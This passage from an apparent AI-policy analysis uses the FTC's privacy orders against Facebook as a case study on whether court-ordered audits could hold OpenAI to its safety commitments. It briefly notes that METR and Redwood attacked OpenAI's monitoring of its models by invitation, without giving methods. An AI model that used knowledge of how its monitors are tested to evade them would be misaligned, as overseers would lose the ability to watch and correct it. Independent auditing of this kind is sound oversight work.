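The request required little of OpenAI, and it came a month after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Backing a specific bill with penalties large enough to affect its own decisions would be better evidence of commitment. OpenAI could also add the monitoring to its binding framework without waiting for California to change the law.

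### Facebook's privacy order

California's suit asks for an injunction, so a court order could govern OpenAI's conduct. Facebook's experience shows what a legally binding order can achieve over many years.

In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. It banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to run a privacy programme. An independent professional had to assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

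Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively enough to protect users' information in the two years to February 2017. Yet during that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale of the problem only in 2018, from journalists and a whistleblower.

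In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. Facebook did not admit the violations. According to the FTC, one began four months after the order became final, when Facebook stopped warning users on its main privacy settings page that apps their friends used could receive their information, but continued to share that information.

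The penalty was 5,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53 and equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Spread over the six and a half years since Facebook removed the notice, it came to roughly $2 million a day, while the company's revenue had reached about $153 million a day by 2018. Facebook's shares rose when the likely amount became known. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, which they considered too weak.

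The order did not prevent the alleged violations, and the assessments did not reveal them. But the order made the penalty possible, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Its most useful effect was probably to make a second lapse far more expensive than the first.

The FTC's next order, which a court approved in 2020, suggests what the FTC thought was wrong with the earlier assessments. The assessor now had to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told it. The FTC could also approve and remove the assessor. In 2023, the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the 2020 order as well. Meta denied this accusation.

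This evidence comes from one company, and privacy controls are easier to test than the behaviour of an advanced AI model. Still, the contrast between the two sets of assessments suggests that a legally ordered audit is informative only if the auditor can look for problems that the company has not mentioned. When METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring by invitation, they had more freedom to do this than PwC seems to have used under a federal order. A legal order could also require the developer to let the auditors return and penalise it for refusing, neither of which applied to METR and Redwood's review.
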